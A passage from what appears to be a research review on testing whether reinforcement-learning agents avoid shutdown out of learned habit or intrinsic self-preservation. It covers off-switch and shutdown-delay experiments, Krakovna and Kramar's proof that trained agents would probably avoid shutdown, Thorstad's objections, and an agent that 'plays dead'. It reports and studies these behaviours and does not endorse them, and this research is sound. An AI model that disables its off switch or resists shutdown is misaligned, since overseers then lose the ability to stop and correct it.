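The smaller network also began at 67 percent but reached only 90 percent with unlimited levels. An agent that almost never fails on its training levels may therefore fail on a third of new ones, and watching it on the training levels would not reveal this.

A level also counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time, so these figures are not death rates. Kenton and colleagues counted deaths in a simplified CoinRun with lava as its only hazard and at most 200 training levels. Agents that played a small set of training levels perfectly still died on some new ones. Here, averaging several networks made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the fatal mistake is the jump, and no action after it can keep the character from landing in the lava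 a few steps later.

With enough variety in training, agents avoid deadly obstacles in places where they have never seen them. Learned avoidance can explain this by itself. New levels contain the same types of obstacles as the training levels, and the networks in CoinRun apply the same filters to every part of the image. If an agent has learned to assign a low value to the way an obstacle looks, it will therefore do so wherever the obstacle appears on the screen.

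CoinRun also contains an ending that agents seek, because collecting the coin ends the level. This limits how strong an intrinsic motive could be. Suppose an agent receives a private bonus b for every step it continues, and the coin pays r. If it stands beside the coin for n steps before taking it, it collects

b · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · r

where γ is the discount factor. This is more than r, the payoff for taking the coin at once, whenever b is greater than (1 − γ) · r. Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a bonus of more than a thousandth of the coin's reward would make waiting worthwhile. An agent that weighs these options and takes the coin immediately must have a smaller bonus than that.

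However, an agent can run to the right out of habit, without weighing anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved it to the middle. The agents typically ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the end and getting the coin had been the same thing in training, so success there could not show which of the two the agents had learned to pursue. When the researchers instead placed coins at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agents collected coins anywhere in new levels.

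### Guarding against monsters that are gone

The same ambiguity can affect protective behavior. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chased the agent. The agent received a reward of 1 for each apple, −1 for colliding with a monster without a shield, and 0 for picking up a shield. If the agent was carrying a shield, a collision destroyed both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. The best policy is to gather shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

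Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. All of them then ran for 200 steps without further training. The agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters had been present for almost all of their training, so always seeking shields had worked about as well as seeking them only when they were useful. These agents had rarely encountered the situation they faced later in the test, when the monsters were gone.

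The agents' behavior lay between the two policies. They collected fewer shields than an agent that always prefers shields would, so the absence of monsters had some effect. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

Monsters reduced the score but did not end the episode, so this experiment concerns avoidance of harm rather than of termination. It is still a useful warning for anyone who tests termination avoidance by removing the reason for it. An agent that keeps avoiding the end of an episode after continuing has become worthless may have a motive to continue for its own sake. But it may also never have encountered a worthless continuation in training, and its avoidance may persist for the same reason that the shield-gathering did. An experimenter can check by training a second group of agents on more varied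 episodes. If the avoidance disappears in that group, an intrinsic motive is a poor explanation for the first group's avoidance.

### A button that disables an off switch

The off-switch world does not include a transfer test, although it looks more like a test of self-preservation than the lava world does. The agent's path to the goal runs through a corridor with an interruption cell. Each time the agent enters this cell, it has a 50 percent chance of being held there until the episode ends, losing 1 point per step. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption.

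In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, an uninterrupted run scores 42 points in 8 steps if the agent skips the button and 38 points in 12 steps if it presses it. An interrupted run scores −100. Skipping the button therefore averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 points, while pressing it scores 38.

A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, although both had the same reward and the same world. They differed because of how they learn. When the environment interrupts an agent that is trying to go left, it makes the agent move up into a wall instead. Rainbow recorded the result under "up", the move that took place, so interruptions did not lower its value for "left". A2C learned from the total reward that its behavior brought, including in interrupted runs. Leike and colleagues had to make a small change to Rainbow's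 code to get Rainbow's result, because it depends on whether the agent records the move it chose or the move that took place.

A2C's use of the button is weak evidence for any self-preservation. The agent practiced with this button and this interruption cell throughout training, so a stored habit is enough to explain it. The interruption also doesn't end the episode. The agent keeps losing points on every step, so it would score better if the episode stopped. Even if the interruption did end the episode, skipping the button would be worth about 20 points, compared with 38 for using it, so the reward alone would favor the button in either version.

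A transfer test would have to change the interruption after training. For example, an experimenter could change the cell's appearance or offer a different way to disable it, and then see whether A2C still took the detour.

### Buttons that postpone shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) test agents on boards they have not seen, where the agents can choose how long to continue. Each episode ends after a set number of steps, but the agent can add more by entering a cell with a shutdown-delay button. In one example, shutdown comes after two steps. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in that time, or press a button that adds one step and collect a coin worth 4.

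The researchers drew up 34 board designs for training and turned them into 976 boards by rotating, reflecting and shifting them. The 200 test boards came from separate designs, so no test board was a rotated or reflected training board. The agents trained for 100 million steps, using A2C or a related method called PPO, and did not learn during the test. (The researchers also trained language models in a similar way.)

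Their main measure, neutrality, describes how much an agent varies the length of its episodes on a given board. If Pr(L = l) is the probability that an episode lasts l steps, then

neutrality = − Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. This is the Shannon entropy of the episode length, a standard measure of unpredictability. Suppose a board offers two lengths. An agent that presses the button half the time scores −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1, the maximum. An agent that presses it 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47. An agent that always presses it scores 0, and so does an agent that never does.

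Conventionally trained agents, which received each coin's value as reward, scored 0.000 on the test boards. Agents trained to vary their episode length scored 0.747 with PPO and 0.769 with A2C. On a single board with two lengths, an agent would score 0.75 if it chose one length about 79 percent of the time.

The training method comes from an earlier paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. It makes an agent play the same board many times in a row, 32 times in this experiment, and pays less for a length the more often the agent has already chosen it. On the i-th run, a coin of value c pays

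λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. The constant λ was 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the longer episode in its first two runs on a board with two lengths. If it chooses the longer episode again, the multiplier is 0.9^(2−1) = 0.9. If it switches to the shorter episode, the multiplier is 0.9^(0−1), or about 1.11.

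Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer episodes, because the best coin at either length counts as 1. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. The earlier paper proved that a policy which maximizes this reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

The varied training also improved coin collection on new boards. Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained to vary their length collected 0.74 of the coins available given the length they had chosen, compared with 0.67 (PPO) and 0.64 (A2C) for conventional agents. The researchers suggest that acting at random during training kept the agents from memorizing boards.

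As in CoinRun, the variety of training boards made a large difference. PPO agents trained for 20 million steps on only the 34 original boards scored 0.52 on neutrality in the test, while those trained on all 976 scored 0.81. Learned indifference to episode length, like learned obstacle avoidance, may therefore fail to carry over to new boards.

The conventional agents are more interesting for telling self-preservation from learned avoidance, because nobody trained them to be indifferent. Their score of 0.000 shows that they almost always chose the same length on a given board, but it doesn't show which length. Cullen and colleagues illustrate a typical conventional agent's policy on one test board. The agent almost always presses the button, which leads to more reward on that board, and then heads for the coin worth 4.

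Cullen and colleagues do not report whether conventional agents also press the button when it gains them no coins. They could find out by dividing the test boards into those where a longer episode allows a larger coin total and those where it does not. An agent that continues only to collect coins should press the button on the first kind of board and have no reason to press it on the second. An agent that values continuing for its own sake and an agent that simply has a habit of visiting buttons should both press it on both kinds. Counting the presses on each kind of board would be easy, since the code is public and a training run took 8 to 27 hours on a laptop.

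On the boards without a gain, an agent might still press the useless button if its network's values are slightly inaccurate. These agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so a one-step detour to the button lowers the value of a coin by only 1 percent. The result would be clearer if the agent lost a coin by pressing the button.

Even then, the test would involve a familiar mechanism. The agents received the board as separate grids of numbers for walls, coins, buttons and their own position, plus another for the time left until shutdown. Each button appeared in its grid as a number giving the length of the delay. This encoding was the same in training and at test, so an agent facing a new arrangement did not have to work out what a button was or what it did. The experiment therefore shows that a learned response to buttons can carry over to new boards, but not whether the same agent would use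 some other means of postponing shutdown.

### What a search for other tests found

A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a game-playing agent learned to avoid one kind of ending and then faced an unfamiliar kind without further training. The search used only one query and did not cover the web or the news, so such an experiment may well exist.

Apart from the shutdown-delay buttons, the nearest result came from an extension of the off-switch world. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) used two kinds of interruption cell, one for an authorized shutdown channel and one for an unauthorized channel, with a button to disable each. The aim was an agent that disables only the unauthorized channel and accepts shutdown through the other. Conventionally trained agents almost never behaved this way, and extra rewards for accepting shutdown did not fix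 this. Agents did so at a high rate when they received the reward they would have earned by refusing shutdown, plus a small bonus for accepting it.

This shows that agents can learn to treat two shutdown mechanisms differently. However, Hudson does not describe testing the agents on a mechanism they had not met before, and the experiment was designed to compare rewards. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks, but its subjects are language-model agents.

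### Separating appearance from effect

In the lava world, CoinRun and the small boards of Kenton and colleagues, everything that looked deadly was deadly. An agent that avoided such hazards could have been responding to their appearance or to the fact that they end the episode. The missing experiment would vary these two things independently:

| | Ends the episode | Does not end the episode |
|---|---|---|
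| **Familiar appearance** | A pit like those in training | A painted pit: looks the same, but is solid floor |
| **Unfamiliar appearance** | A new off switch | A new rug |

Each of the four objects would lie on the shortest path to a reward, with a slightly longer path around it. The test would measure how often the agent takes the longer path. The agent's weights would stay fixed throughout, and the reward and the length of the detour would be the same for every object.

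An agent that has only learned avoidance should avoid whatever looks like a pit, so it goes around both the real pit and the painted one and walks over the switch and the rug. If an agent has general self-preservation and knows what each object does, it should go around the real pit and the switch and walk over the painted pit and the rug. An agent may also combine the two. One that avoids the switch but not the rug, and still hesitates at the painted pit, has some general avoidance along with a habit left over from training.

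The rug is a control, because an agent might avoid anything unfamiliar. If the agent goes around the switch in 60 percent of trials and the rug in 10 percent, then 50 percentage points of its avoidance depend on the switch's effect. If it goes around both in 60 percent of trials, the switch's effect explains none of the avoidance. The switch and the rug should also swap pictures for half of the agents, in case a network responds more strongly to one picture.

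Only the unfamiliar switch tests whether an agent avoids a new shutdown mechanism. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) offers a theoretical prediction for this case. The test is hard to set up because the agent has to know what the switch does. An agent without this information will walk over the switch whatever its motives are, and an agent that learns by stepping on the switch ends the episode by doing so.

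Marking the switch with a sign the agent already knows would not help. If every deadly object in training had a red border, the agent could recognize a new red-bordered object as deadly, but it might just be avoiding red borders, as it avoids the look of a pit. The agent has to learn about the switch itself without learning to avoid it.

### Learning what a device does before there is anything to lose

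One proposed design solves this problem by training an agent in stages. The agent learns to shut itself down when it hears a sound. The design tests whether an agent that reliably does this would block its own hearing if given the chance.

In the first stage, the agent explores without any reward and learns to predict what its actions do. It sometimes has earplugs, and can learn that it never hears the sound after putting them in. In the second stage, it learns to reach goals for reward. The sound plays at random times, and the agent loses points for doing anything but standing still until it stops. It never has earplugs in this stage, so it cannot learn from reward that using them is worthwhile. At test, after training ends, it has both a goal and earplugs for the first time.

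If the agent puts in the earplugs and then walks to the goal, it has combined two things it learned separately, that earplugs prevent the sound and that the sound delays the reward. A habit could not easily explain this, since using earplugs never earned the agent anything in training. Comparing this behavior with what the agent does in rooms without a goal would strengthen the result. Standing still delays no reward in those rooms, so an agent that blocks the sound only to reach goals sooner has no reason to use the earplugs. Raising the reward at the goal, or the expected length of the interruptions, should make such an agent more likely to use the earplugs when there is a goal.

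The sound only pauses the agent, so this would test whether the agent avoids interruption. The same stages would work for the switch and the rug. The agent could first explore rooms that contain both objects and no reward, then learn to reach goals in rooms that contain neither object, and finally encounter both on the way to a goal. Because the first stage has no reward for the switch to cut off, the switch's effect alone should not teach the agent to avoid it. This holds only if the training method adds no bonus for continuing, such as the one for varied actions in the lunar landing experiments.

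The test also needs an agent that plans using a learned model of its surroundings, and the model has to cover events that bring no reward. Some planners, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn a model that predicts only rewards, values and their own choice of actions. If every reward in the first stage is zero, a model trained this way may learn little about what earplugs or switches do. A model that predicts the next observation would be more suitable.

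An agent that ignores the earplugs might be indifferent to interruption, or its model might have failed to apply what it learned in empty rooms to a room with a goal. The experimenter can check for this failure by having the model predict, in a room with a goal, what the agent will hear after putting the earplugs in.

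## A proof that trained agents would avoid shutdown in new situations

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind make the most specific prediction about how a trained agent would treat an unfamiliar off switch. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they conclude from a mathematical proof, without running experiments, that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

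Earlier theorems, such as the one behind Turner and colleagues' two-room example, showed that most possible reward functions favor keeping options open. But training shapes an agent's goal, so a trained agent could be an exception. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider only the goals that fit the agent's training.

### Goals that fit the training

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal during training, modeled as a reward function that may differ from the one the designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best available in each state it visited during training.

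In CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level, this set includes reward functions that reward getting the coin and others that reward reaching the end. It also includes many versions of each that differ only in their rewards for states the agent never visited. Those rewards had no effect on training, so training could not rule out any of these versions.

In the proof, the agent is in one of these unvisited states. One action always leads to a terminal state, which is also new to the agent. The other actions lead elsewhere, including to states the agent can revisit repeatedly, the simplest example being a room where it can stay. The agent's goal may reward any of these states, including the terminal state, but the agent can collect the terminal state's reward only once.

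### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the agent can shut down or enter one of four rooms and stay there forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room that gives a reward of r per step is worth 10r, while a shutdown that gives a reward of r once is worth r. The first row of the table shows a goal that favors shutdown. Each of the other rows swaps the shutdown reward with the reward for one of the rooms.

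| Goal | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Shutdown (5, against 4 for room A) |
| Swap with A | 0.4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Room A (50) |
| Swap with B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Room B (50) |
| Swap with C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | Room C (50) |
| Swap with D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | Room D (50) |

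The agent visited none of these places in training, so all five goals fit its training equally well. Four of the five avoid shutdown.

The general argument uses the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits counted for less. Call this number V. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, then

reward for shutdown ≥ V · reward for the room

so whenever V is greater than 1, shutdown has the larger reward. After the swap, the agent can collect this larger reward V times in the room, or collect the smaller one once by shutting down. It therefore avoids shutdown.

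If n revisitable states have a V above 1, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it. No counterpart is counted twice, because the largest reward is always in the revisitable state that took part in the swap. A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, then implies that in any group of goals that rearrange the same rewards, those that avoid shutdown outnumber those that choose it by at least n to 1. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the group therefore avoid shutdown, which is 80 percent when n = 4.

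This figure is a minimum. The five rewards in the table can be arranged in 120 ways, and the agent shuts down only in the 24 (exactly 20 percent) that give the 5 to shutdown. If the rewards were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, some room would always give at least 4 per step and be worth at least 40, so the agent would avoid shutdown in all 120 arrangements.

A higher discount factor increases the number of states counted. At 0.9, a room where the agent can stay has a V above 1 if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, and at 0.99, within 459 steps.

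The agents in this proof have no intrinsic self-preservation. Their goals assign rewards to places, with no bonus for continuing, and an agent whose goal rewards shutdown highly enough shuts down at once. The others avoid shutdown only because it would cut off a reward they could keep collecting. Their self-preservation is purely instrumental, so even if 80 percent of agents avoided a new off switch, that would not be evidence of an intrinsic motive.

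### Assumptions that a game player could violate

Krakovna and Kramar list their main assumptions. The agent has learned a goal, and training was equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. Rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. There are finitely many states and actions.

Some game-playing agents may not have learned a goal at all, and the agents in the lava world had probably learned a sequence of moves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more goal-like behavior in 108 agents trained to reach particular colored shapes in mazes. Without further training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. They used three quarters of the pairs to score how strongly each agent preferred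 each object. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences outside training, although none faced a choice about shutdown.

In the same experiment, agents tended to pursue unfamiliar objects that resembled the one they had learned to seek, especially in shape. This is evidence that training does not pick evenly from the compatible goals. If it did, an agent's preferences among unfamiliar objects would be unrelated to the object it had learned to seek. After a second stage of training with a different goal, agents also kept some preference for features they had learned to value in the first.

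Chance partly determines which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze game and then gave them an ambiguous choice between color and shape. Retraining with only a different random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, could change an agent's preference. But this variation does not mean that every goal compatible with the training is equally likely.

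Negative rewards can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the five rewards in the example were −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. Staying in any room would give a total reward of −10 or less, while shutting down would give −5 or more, so the agent would shut down under all 120 arrangements. The assumption is about the learned goal, which may differ from the training reward, but an agent trained with a penalty for every step could easily learn a goal with negative rewards. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 per step until they reached the object.

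Game-playing agents usually meet the discounting assumption, since researchers often train them with discount factors of 0.99 or higher. They often violate the assumption about familiar states. If a new room opens back onto an ordinary level, the agent can return to states whose rewards training has already constrained, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also seems to require the reverse, that the agent could not have reached the new area from its training levels. Otherwise, moving a large reward into that area could make the agent's training behavior suboptimal, and the swapped goal would no longer be compatible with that behavior.

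Finally, the proof treats the agent as choosing optimally in the new state, which means that it must know where each action leads.

### A result that would count against the prediction

An experimenter could train 100 agents with different random seeds, fix their weights, and place each in front of two unfamiliar doors. One door ends the episode. The other leads to an area with four rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them but can't go back through the door. If the assumptions hold, at least about 80 of the agents should choose the rooms. A result near 50 would count against the prediction, but it would not show which assumption had failed.

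If each of the five rooms had its own door, an agent that chose doors at random would avoid shutdown 80 percent of the time, which would look like confirmation. With two doors, it would avoid shutdown 50 percent of the time.

The experimenter could then put 19 rooms behind the second door, which raises the predicted minimum to 95 percent. If the avoidance were learned, there would be no reason for the number of rooms out of sight to affect it. A rate that stayed at 80 percent would also count against the prediction.

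Telling the agents what lies behind the doors is harder here than in the earplug design. If they explored the rooms beforehand, even without reward, the rooms would become states visited in training, and the proof excludes such states. The agents would have to learn about the rooms another way, such as from a map or a description.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of an even draw. He asks the reader to imagine coming across an unattended pet albino snake. The reader could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children, or walk away. Most people would walk away, and adding more bad options would hardly change that, because experience has taught them that stealing and cruelty are wrong.

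Under an even draw, experience would give no such guidance. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes could still have learned nothing about albino snakes. A goal that favors stealing the albino snake would be just as likely as its swapped counterpart, which favors walking away. The chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with every option added.

Thorstad argues that today's leading systems instead learn to recognize features of situations, such as theft, and apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. An agent facing an unfamiliar shutdown choice may have learned from similar ones to honor shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few such requests, but points out that the theorem does not show this.

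He adds that an even draw is hard to define when there are infinitely many possible reward functions, and suggests making the set finite by limiting and rounding the rewards. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that such shutdown choices are common, or that avoiding shutdown in them would lead to catastrophe.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad makes two related objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems, and expects many of his remarks to apply to later theorems that build on them. In one objection, he replaces the terminal state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. Suppose the agent can stay in any of 20 states in Dreamland or four rooms elsewhere. If each of these 24 places is equally likely to have the highest reward, that reward will be in Dreamland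 20 times out of 24, so a patient enough agent would usually go there.

If agents would behave this way, designers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if agents would treat Dreamland much like shutdown because its states are so similar, counting states is a poor guide to their behavior.

The other objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so versions of that goal with the values swapped matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. This person could not easily have had those two values the other way around.

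The best reply is that the argument can survive a fairly uneven draw. Krakovna and Kramar call the even draw a simplifying assumption and ask for work that relaxes it. Suppose training makes each goal that favors shutdown up to w times as likely as each of its swapped counterparts. The same counting then gives

chance of avoiding shutdown ≥ n/(n + w)

With n = 4 and w = 4, the minimum falls from 80 to 50 percent. With 100 revisitable states, w would have to reach 100 to lower it to 50 percent. To make shutdown the likely choice, training therefore has to favor, by a factor greater than n, goals that accept shutdown. That is plausible for a system trained on many shutdown requests, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of an agent trained only to play a game.

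The Dreamland objection is harder to answer. One possible reply is to count only states that differ in ways that might matter to the agent's goal, so that 20 rooms for counting sheep would be treated as one. But four identical rooms in a game would then also be treated as one, and the minimum would fall to 1/2. So the prediction is strongest where the alternatives to shutdown are varied.

Other ways of sampling goals give different results. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites J. Dmitri Gallow's analysis of randomly selected desires, which concludes that the odds of an agent making choices that promote its own survival should be no better than even. Clark responds that any goal that takes time to achieve gives the agent a reason to keep running, but concedes that this doesn't establish how strong the reason is.

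If Thorstad is right that lessons from training carry over to new situations, an agent's response to a new off switch depends on what the switch resembles in its training. An agent that learned to honor shutdown requests might accept the switch. An agent that lost reward at every ending in training might avoid it, which would be learned avoidance. His objection therefore weakens the case for expecting instrumental self-preservation, but it doesn't imply that game-playing agents would accept shutdown.

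### When acceptance of shutdown carries over

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will still accept it in a slightly different one. The paper proves that it will under certain conditions and describes a case in which it will not.

One result covers agents that pursue a known reward function almost perfectly. Suppose that in one environment, every policy with a value within 0.2 of the optimum reaches shutdown in an average of at most 30 steps. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 0.1 of the optimum then reaches shutdown in an average of at most 31 steps. In general, the allowed shortfall halves and the time limit rises by one step.

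In this proof, two states are close if each action brings a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. A red off switch and a blue one with the same effects are therefore at distance zero. This definition suits an agent that acts almost optimally in both environments, but a trained network may respond to the color, so the result does not rule out learned avoidance.

The result also requires that no other state in the new environment be too similar to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with an agent that "plays dead". They reroute every path to shutdown to a near-copy of that state, which gives a tiny reward and lets the agent escape with a small probability at each step. However small this change is, nearly optimal agents never reach the real shutdown state. If the escape probability is 0.001, an agent stays in the copy for 1,000 steps on average, and an observer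 watching for 100 steps would see it leave only about 10 percent of the time. Experimenters should therefore check that the episode has ended, since an agent that has only stopped moving may start again.

Their other result covers fixed policies whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, such as language models, and it does not require a known reward function. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than

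size of change · 1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · number of shutdown states

Here λ describes how slowly the agent reaches shutdown. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.9. The size of the change combines how far the policy's inputs have moved with how much the effects of its actions have changed.

With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 10 × 11 = 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 1.1 percentage points. If the chance of shutting down is 1 percent per step, the multiplier is 100 × 101 = 10,100, and the bound does not rule out the same change lowering the probability from 1 to 0.

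Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their results allow may be too small to be useful in practice. They also expect the bound for language models to weaken as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish testing from real use. Neither result rules out an agent that resists shutdown for a while and gives in later.

Neither the stability results nor Krakovna and Kramar's proof is likely to cover a familiar game level with one new off switch. The change is probably too large for the stability results, and the proof excludes cases where the agent can still reach states from its training.

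## Paying an agent to stop, or charging it to continue

Krakovna and Kramar argue that a trained agent avoids shutdown because it can collect more reward by continuing. If that is its only reason, the reward it needs to be offered to stop should depend on how much it would get by continuing.

### What the price depends on

On the platform with the pit, suppose each step pays r and the agent adds a private bonus b. Stepping into the pit is worth only the payment on offer, so the indifference price P equals the value of staying on the platform forever:

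P = (r + b) + γ(r + b) + γ²(r + b) + … = (r + b)/(1 − γ)

An agent's choices usually vary from trial to trial, so the experimenter has to make each offer many times and find the one the agent accepts half the time.

Suppose an agent's price is 15 when the reward per step, r, is 1, and 25 when r is 2. Raising r by 1 increased the price by 10, so 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Extending the line back to r = 0 gives a price of 5, which the agent would demand for giving up steps that carry no reward. In the formula, this price is b/(1 − γ), so b = 0.5.

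The price of 15 alone would not have shown this, because four quite different agents would ask for it:

| Agent | Price at r = 1 | Price at r = 2 | Line extended to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 per step, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| No bonus, more patient (γ = 0.933) | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| No bonus, γ = 0.9, overestimates the value of continuing by half | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| No bonus, γ = 0.9, overestimates the value of continuing by 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 |

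The second price rules out patience and proportional overestimates as explanations for the first agent's behavior, but not an error of constant size. To rule that out, the experimenter needs a separate check on what the agent expects to earn, such as a choice between two routes that both let the agent continue.

An agent that only partly adjusts to the new reward can also appear to have a bonus. Suppose an agent with no bonus asks for 10 at r = 1. When r doubles, its price should rise to 20, but if its estimate moves only halfway, it asks for 15. The line through these two prices has a slope of 5 and an intercept of 5, which would imply γ = 0.8 and b = 1. The experimenter could catch this mistake by comparing the implied discount factor with the one used in training.

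The test can instead charge the agent for continuing. Setting P = 0 in the formula gives r = −b, so an agent with a bonus of 0.5 stays when it loses 0.4 per step and leaves when it loses 0.6. The discount factor drops out, so this version measures the bonus without assuming anything about the agent's patience, though it still requires the agent to register the charge.

### Agents with no price until they are retrained

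An agent with learned avoidance may refuse every offer, and so have no indifference price, because announcing a payment does not change its stored values.

Further training would teach the agent to step into the pit for the payment. Suppose it has stored a value of 10 for stepping back and 0 for stepping in. If it receives 20 each time it falls in by accident, and each fall moves its estimate for stepping in a tenth of the way toward 20, that estimate passes 10 after seven falls, and the agent steps in by choice from then on.

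Planning agents may have the same problem. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) changed the reward for ending an episode in a gridworld with two terminal states. One state gave a reward of 4, the other gave 2, and there were no other rewards. After agents had learned the whole board, the researchers cut the larger reward to 1. The agents then practiced only in a small area around that terminal state, which they could not leave without ending the episode. A good planner should infer from this practice that the other terminal state is now the better goal from almost everywhere on the board.

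A planner that recalculated the value of every state adapted at once. Two agents that only stored action values needed more training across the whole board. While they adapted, their failures added up to the equivalent of about 15,000 training steps for one and 40,000 for the other. For a planner with an accurate model that updated only the value of its current state, the total was about 1,700 steps.

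Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran a simplified version of the test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two neural-network agents that learn a model from images. Both adapted poorly, as DeepMind's MuZero had in the earlier study. (These two agents moved a simulated arm to one of two targets, and each run lasted exactly 1,000 steps whichever target the arm reached.)

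Wan and colleagues also tested two simple planners in a gridworld. One updated only the value of its current state. The other predicted two steps ahead, assuming it would behave as it had before the change. After the payment fell, both mostly moved back and forth and reached neither ending, because their old and new values were inconsistent. Neither planner had a bonus for continuing, but the formula would wrongly give them a positive b because they turned down a payment of 2 when continuing paid nothing.

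These experiments lowered the payment for ending an episode, whereas a test of termination avoidance would usually raise it. In both cases, the agent has to take the new payment into account in every situation the experimenter tests.

### What hermit crabs give up to escape a shock

Animal researchers have measured how much an animal will endure before it stops what it is doing. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely abandon one unless another is available. In an experiment by Appel and Elwood (2009), crabs received electric shocks inside their shells every two seconds, each at a higher voltage than the last. Most eventually got out, at an average of 17.7 volts for those in a preferred type of shell and 15.0 volts for those in a less preferred type.

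Elwood (2025) reviews this and related experiments in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, and argues that leaving the shell is a decision because a reflex would not depend on the shell's quality. He describes the method as a way to determine "how much the animal will pay to avoid the shocks". It resembles measuring the indifference price at two values of r, since the experimenters varied the value of staying and found that the price changed with it.

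A later experiment varied the risk of leaving by putting some crabs in water that smelled of a predator. The voltage rose by 1 volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. Of the crabs that smelled the predator, 41 percent left their shells, compared with 80 percent of those that smelled a harmless animal and 95 percent of those in plain water. Among the crabs that left, the voltage at which they left did not differ between the groups.

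The average voltage did not show the effect because it left out the most reluctant crabs, which were still in their shells at 25 volts. Similarly, if half of a group of agents refused every offer, the average price accepted by the others would not reflect the strongest avoidance. Researchers should therefore report refusals of the highest offer along with the prices.

The crabs' behavior rules out a fixed reflex, but adjusting a trade-off to the stakes does not require much reasoning. Brown and Birch (2025) discuss critics who note that the nematode worm *C. elegans* also makes simple trade-offs, through a mechanism plausibly too simple to support conscious experience. Their subject is pain, but the point also applies to game-playing agents. Two opposing learned tendencies, one toward reward and one away from a hazard, could produce a trade-off that shifts with the reward, even if the agent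 does not represent what termination would cut off.

### Language models and the price of pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the trade-off design to language models. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told it to maximize points, but added that picking 3 would bring momentary pain. One version rated the pain from 1 to 10, and another used eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The researchers ran every prompt 50 times on each of nine models, without further training. When the prompt did not mention pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

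On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the 3 points when the pain was low and mostly gave them up once the pain passed a threshold. The researchers fitted a curve to the choices and took the threshold to be the intensity at which the model was as likely to pick 3 as not.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level on both scales. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may explain this, and that the models could still have an underlying graded sense of how bad the pain is. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether such a model would accept the pain for a large enough reward or was simply responding to the word "pain".

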